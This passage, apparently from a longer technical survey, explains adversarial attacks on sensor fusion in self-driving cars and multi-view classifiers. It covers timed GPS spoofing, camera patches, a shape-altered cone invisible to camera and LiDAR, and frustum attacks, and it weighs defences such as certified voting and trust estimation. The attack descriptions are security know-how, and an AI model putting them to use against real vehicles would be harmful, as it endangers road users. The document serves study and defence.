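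Weights can also change over time, and an attacker can wait until the sensor under attack has a high weight. Suppose a car estimates its position from GPS, with a typical error of 1 metre, and from matching laser scans to a map, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The standard weight on GPS is 1%, so a false GPS position one metre off moves the estimate by a centimetre. On a featureless stretch of road, the laser error may rise to 2 metres. The weight on GPS then rises to 80%, and the same false position moves the estimate by 80 centimetres.

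Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, describe an attack of this kind. It falsifies GPS only at moments when GPS can override the more reliable sources, and it pushed cars off the road in tests with fused positioning. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

### Camera and radar

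Neural networks that fuse sensors have no fixed weight for each sensor, but researchers can disturb one sensor and measure how much the output degrades. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, did this with five published networks, using recordings from nuScenes, a large dataset of real drives. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, and the other three estimate distances.

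They disturbed either the camera or the radar, never both. They blurred the front camera's pictures in seven ways and simulated a lens held in front of the camera. They modelled the motion blur on an earlier attack that used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. For the radar, they falsified distances, deleted points or added false ones. The table shows the change in each network's performance under some of the strongest settings. For detectors, this is the change in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed and false detections. For the other networks, it is the change in average distance error.

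| Network | Camera blurred vertically | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection score) | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN (detection score) | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (distance error) | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error) | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN (distance error) | +333% | +17% | +2% |

Even the mildest vertical blur raised the distance errors by between 37% and 251%, depending on the network.

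Zhou and colleagues attribute radar's apparent security to how little these networks use it. The radar in nuScenes returns only scattered points, while the camera supplies a dense picture. The detectors typically look for objects in the picture first and keep only the radar points that match one. They also give doubtful radar points less influence. A false radar point therefore does little harm, but true radar points also do little to correct a bad picture. Similarly, in a weighted average, giving a sensor less weight limits the damage if it is falsified but also limits how much it can help when another sensor is attacked.

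The two kinds of disturbance have no common scale, so the table cannot show which sensor is easier to attack. The detectors' scores also hardly fell between medium and strong blur, possibly because only the front camera was affected. Nobody optimised these disturbances against the networks. A pattern designed to mislead a particular network could do more damage than blur, and carefully placed false radar points could do more than random ones.

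### Patches on the camera side

Cars with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, might be less vulnerable to attacks on their cameras, because detectors that use only LiDAR are more accurate than those that use only cameras. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this by attacking only the camera input of six detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR.

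Their method first finds where a network is vulnerable. It searches the whole picture for changes that hide objects, while a penalty keeps the changed area small. The places where changes remain despite the penalty are the sensitive ones. Four of the six detectors were sensitive mainly where there were objects. The other two, both versions of a design called BEVFusion, were sensitive all over the picture, including the road.

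Cheng and colleagues then designed patches to be printed and put in place. A patch on the road lowered the detection score from 0.824 to 0.353 in one BEVFusion network and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other, but it hardly affected the remaining four networks. A patch on the object itself worked against all six. On average, it lowered the detection confidence for that object from 0.728 to 0.156 and left the detection of other objects almost unchanged.

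The untouched LiDAR clearly did little to protect the six fused detectors, which lost between 69% and 89% of their confidence, while a camera-only detector lost 90%. This comparison is rough because the camera-only detector also differs from the others in design. Fusion even made the two BEVFusion networks vulnerable to road patches, which did not fool the camera-only detector at all. A flat patch barely affects laser reflections, so the attack would probably not have affected a detector that used only LiDAR.

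In the weighted average, a sensor's weight determines both its contribution to accuracy and its influence under attack, but in a neural network the two can differ. The camera contributed less than the LiDAR to accuracy on clean data, but an attacker could still use it to override the LiDAR. Measuring how much accuracy a sensor adds therefore doesn't show how much damage an attacker can do through it.

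In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with and without a patch and put the photographs into recorded scenes with matching geometry. Confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217 with the patch. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, so the experiment tested the printed patch but not a complete car.

### What to do when two sensors disagree

A simpler fusion method would have defeated these patches. If the camera and LiDAR each detect objects separately, and the car reports anything that either finds, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car report a pedestrian that isn't there.

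The table assumes that each sensor misses 5% of real objects and reports an object in 1% of empty scenes, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Report an object if … | Missed objects | False objects | Sensors to deceive to hide one | Sensors to deceive to invent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.25% | 2.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
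| At least two of three sensors detect it | 0.73% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

As with two exact copies of an input, a disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one. A designer with only two sensors therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking unnecessarily, but hard braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

Attackers have made a LiDAR register a vehicle that isn't there by firing timed laser pulses at it. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, this is difficult against modern scanners at distances under five metres. They consider it more practical to make the false vehicle appear farther away and move. The car's traffic-prediction software may then predict a collision, causing the car to brake hard.

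### One object that hides from both

Engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defence because an attacker is unlikely to deceive every sensor at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to deceive both sensors together. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it has little effect on a LiDAR. A laser aimed at the LiDAR had not been shown to fool a camera-based detector. Combining the two attacks would take two devices and precise timing.

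They changed the object's shape because shape affects both where laser pulses reflect and how light and shadow fall in a picture. Starting from a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, they moved points on its surface little by little until the detectors no longer found it. They worked out which way to move each point by computing gradients through a simulation of the picture and the laser scan. The result looks like a slightly worn or broken cone.

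The attack targeted the fusion systems in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source software packages for self-driving cars. For each of three types of object, it succeeded more than 91% of the time across 100 recorded driving scenes. It kept working when the car approached from other positions and angles. Objects designed to attack one fusion system also worked against others about 75% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

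They also 3D-printed the objects. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. They tested the camera and LiDAR together only at miniature scale, where the object went undetected by both at 85 to 90% of 20 random positions.

This is a common-mode attack. The second sensor makes the object harder to design but no harder to place, as with the patches that several cameras see. Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the full fusion algorithm, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a manufacturer's private system.

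Adding a third type of sensor may not prevent attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, reports that a 2024 study used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

Attackers can also exploit the sensor hardware. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey attacks in which a sensor responds to a signal it was not built to measure. For example, ultrasound or a modulated laser can inject commands into a microphone, and sound at the right frequency can make a motion sensor falsely register movement. The researchers conclude that multi-sensor fusion cannot completely defend against such attacks.

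Redundant motion sensors can be harder to attack with sound if they have different resonant frequencies. The sound has to match a sensor's resonant frequency, so one tone can disturb any number of identical sensors. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that Pixhawk, a drone controller, contains several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies. To disturb them all, an attacker would presumably need several tones at once.

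### Classifiers with several views

Many classifiers outside cars receive several views of the same thing, such as different sets of measurements taken from one image. Some estimate how certain each view is and give the more certain views more influence. This resembles weighting sensors by precision, except that the weight depends on the input, so an attacker who alters a view can also raise its weight.

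A common way to combine such views is Dempster's rule. Each view assigns a belief to every class and keeps the rest as uncertainty, so that all the numbers add up to 1. For two views with beliefs b_k and b′_k in class k and uncertainties u and u′, the combined belief is

(b_k·b′_k + b_k·u′ + b′_k·u)/(1 − M),

where M is the sum of the products of the two views' beliefs in different classes. Suppose two honest views each believe 0.6 in the right class and are otherwise uncertain. Together they reach a belief of 0.84. Now add a third view, which an attacker has altered to believe 0.95 in the wrong class. The combined belief in the wrong class is 0.75, and in the right class it is 0.21. A majority vote would have been correct.

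In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in eight existing methods on six datasets. They altered one randomly chosen view of each example with a ten-step gradient attack, changing each value by at most 8/255. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight methods and for RDML, the paper's proposed defence, on photographs of faces and of clothing.

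| Method | Faces, no attack | Faces, one view attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, one view attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 92 | 18 | 95 | 31 |
| ETMC | 94 | 40 | 96 | 75 |
| ECML | 94 | 42 | 95 | 18 |
| PDF | 91 | 11 | 99 | 15 |
| RDML | 98 | 89 | 99 | 91 |

TMC combines its views by Dempster's rule. ECML, which also uses beliefs and uncertainties, was more certain under attack than on clean faces, so its uncertainty could not be used to detect the attack.

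RDML also combines its views by Dempster's rule, so the improvement comes from how it assigns beliefs. Wang and colleagues first trained the part that produces the beliefs on examples with randomly attacked views. RDML then uses this part to separate each view's features into reliable and suspicious ones. It repairs some of the suspicious features and reduces the influence of the rest. Without the pretrained part, accuracy on attacked faces fell from 89% to 52%, and without the separation step it fell to 5%.

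Training existing methods on attacked examples had inconsistent effects. It raised ECML's accuracy on attacked clothing examples from 18% to 91% but lowered ETMC's from 75% to 20%. RDML's figures may be somewhat high because the step that separates its features uses random numbers. As with other randomised defences, an attack that averages over the random numbers could do better than the one Wang and colleagues used.

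Their accuracy tests also covered only one altered view. In *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, Ma (2026) compared attacks on one of two views with attacks on both. The task was to predict whether the price of gold in Shanghai would rise or fall the next day. One view was a picture of the price chart for the last 15 trading days, and the other was a grid of 15 technical indicators computed from the same market data.

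Ma allowed each pixel to change by at most one step out of 255. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 means always right, 0 means no better than guessing and −1 means always wrong. Early fusion stacks the two pictures before the network processes them, while late fusion processes each picture separately and then combines the results.

| Network | No attack | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
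|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, early fusion | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Small, late fusion | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | 0.10 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Late fusion preserved most of the small network's score when the attacker changed only the indicators, but it did not do so in the larger ResNet-18. With early fusion, adding a view gave the attacker more input to change. A small network that used only the chart scored −0.09 under attack, while one that stacked both views scored −0.32 when both were attacked.

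All of the clean scores are low. Ma tested only on days followed by a price movement of at least 0.6%, because on the full data the networks did little better than guessing. That left 279 test days, and with so few, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.06 in either direction. The scores near −1 are far outside that range, but the differences between the small networks' clean scores are not. Ma suggests that the untouched view provides evidence when the other is attacked. However, neither half of the late-fusion network predicted much when Ma tested it separately, so the network can't simply have relied on the untouched half.

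The indicator picture also contains exact copies, because Ma enlarged a 15 by 15 grid to 256 by 256 pixels, repeating each number across about 290 pixels. As with the enlarged digits, averaging each block would help against a total budget, by a factor of about 17 in this case, but not against the per-pixel budget that Ma used.

Ma describes the attacks as a stress test of the networks, not as something a real trader could do. A more realistic attacker would falsify the market data, which would change both views together. But a system that receives the original data can recompute the indicators, so it would detect a change made only to the indicator picture.

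Some evidence favours fusion. *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Multi-View Deep Learning Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) divides network traffic data into five views and finds that intrusion detection models using all five withstand attacks better than models using one. But its attacks use a single gradient step, so the advantage of fusion could shrink under a stronger attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence also looked strong until other researchers attacked it properly.

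### What the tests leave open

For cars, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, but researchers had tested only 4 of them against fused sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, found the same imbalance.

The other 55 attacks may be less dangerous than they appear. An attack that makes an object vanish from a LiDAR scan can fail if the camera still finds it. Most cars also track objects over time, so missing a pedestrian in one frame may not cause an accident. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on tracking and prediction have to work over many frames, and that sustaining a prediction error for six frames is much harder than causing it in one.

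But the few tests with fusion may also overstate the protection. Testing an attack designed for one camera reveals little about what a fusion-aware attacker could do. The older patches failed against several cameras, but newer ones succeeded. Khan and colleagues go further and argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy itself. In a simulation, they combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals to create phantom objects that single-sensor defences did not detect.

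However, adding a sensor to the weighted average never increases the worst-case error if the designer chooses the weights for the attacker's budget, because the designer can give a useless sensor zero weight. The danger comes from combining sensors using weights or a network chosen without an attacker in mind. Cheng and colleagues' road patches are an example.

None of these experiments added sensors one at a time and measured how the attacker's budget had to grow. Cars have few types of sensor, and the budgets for a printed patch, a laser and a 3D-printed cone are hard to compare. So the √n growth in the thermometer model remains untested on real sensor systems.

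### Defences and the attackers they cover

The robust weights at the beginning defend against an attacker with a known total budget. A designer who doesn't know the budget can instead limit the weight of any one sensor. The same idea works for Dempster's rule. In the example with two honest views, the altered view prevails only if its belief in the wrong class exceeds 0.84. If the system capped every view's belief at 0.6, the right class would win with a combined belief of 0.68, against 0.19 for the wrong class. However, the system could then no longer make full use of an honest view with very good evidence.

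Other defences try to find the altered source. Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to train a fusion network to recognise which source is inconsistent with the rest, so that it can rely on the others. This covers an attacker who controls one source, as does RDML in Wang and colleagues' tests. Neither offers a guarantee, and if an attacker alters all the sources consistently, there is no inconsistent source to find.

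*MMCert* (2024) provides a guarantee against attacks that alter a limited number of elements in each input, such as the pixels of a picture. The method takes many random samples of the elements of each input, has a model make a prediction from each sample, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a picture and a laser scan have 1,000 elements each, and every sample contains 50 from each. If the attacker alters 5 elements of each input, about 60% of the samples contain no altered element, so the majority vote must still be right if the model was right on every sample before the attack. The guarantee fails with 10 altered elements in each input, because only 36% of the samples are untouched, but it still holds with 10 in one input and none in the other.

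MMCert significantly outperformed an extension of an earlier single-input method in tests on road scenes and emotion recognition. MMCert suits attacks that alter a limited number of elements, each by any amount. It can't protect against an attacker who replaces a whole camera image, because every sample would then contain altered pixels.

COMMIT, another certificate from 2024, is designed for changes to the scene itself, such as a car that is rotated or slightly shifted. Such a change affects the camera and the LiDAR together, so this is a guarantee against a common-mode attack. But it covers only rotations and shifts up to a certain size, and does not cover a cone with an altered shape.

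Trust estimation, as in Hallyburton and Pajic's system, is designed for an attacker who fully controls a few participants in a network. Those participants have valid credentials, so encryption and passwords can't exclude the attacker. The system traces the laser beams in each participant's LiDAR scan to work out which areas that participant could see, so that it doesn't penalize an honest participant whose view is blocked.

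The system also keeps a trust score for every reported object, and can flag or remove any that no reliable participant confirms. Earlier methods relied on at least one participant known to be trustworthy. Hallyburton and Pajic drop this requirement, but their system still needs a central computer that the attacker does not control.

Cross-sensor checks compare what different sensors report about the same scene. According to Zhang and colleagues, these checks work because most attackers can't precisely control the errors they cause or sustain them for long. A false object may jump between frames, move in a way no car could, or cast no shadow in a laser scan. Zhou and colleagues recommend a related approach for cameras and radar, in which the system estimates each sensor's current reliability and switches to the other if one is badly degraded.

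A consistency check between two sensors can compare only quantities that both measure. A camera shows the direction of a car but does not directly measure its distance. An attacker can therefore place false LiDAR points on the line of sight to a real car but at a different distance, and the points will appear consistent with the camera image. Khan and colleagues call these frustum attacks, after the widening volume of space that corresponds to one region of an image. Comparing the two sensors also fails against the altered traffic cone of Cao and colleagues. Neither sensor detects the cone, so the comparison shows no conflict.
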